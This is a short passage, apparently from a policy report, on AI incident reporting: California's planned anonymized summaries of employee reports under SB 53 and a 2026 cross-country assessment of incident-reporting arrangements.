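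From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from employees covered by SB 53. These reports will give the state a second list to compare with the first. Both summaries will contain only anonymous totals, so outsiders won't be able to match individual incidents, but officials could match them privately and publish only the resulting estimate.

Comparisons with other countries are not yet very useful. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the rest, a low number of reports may mean only that there is nowhere to send them.
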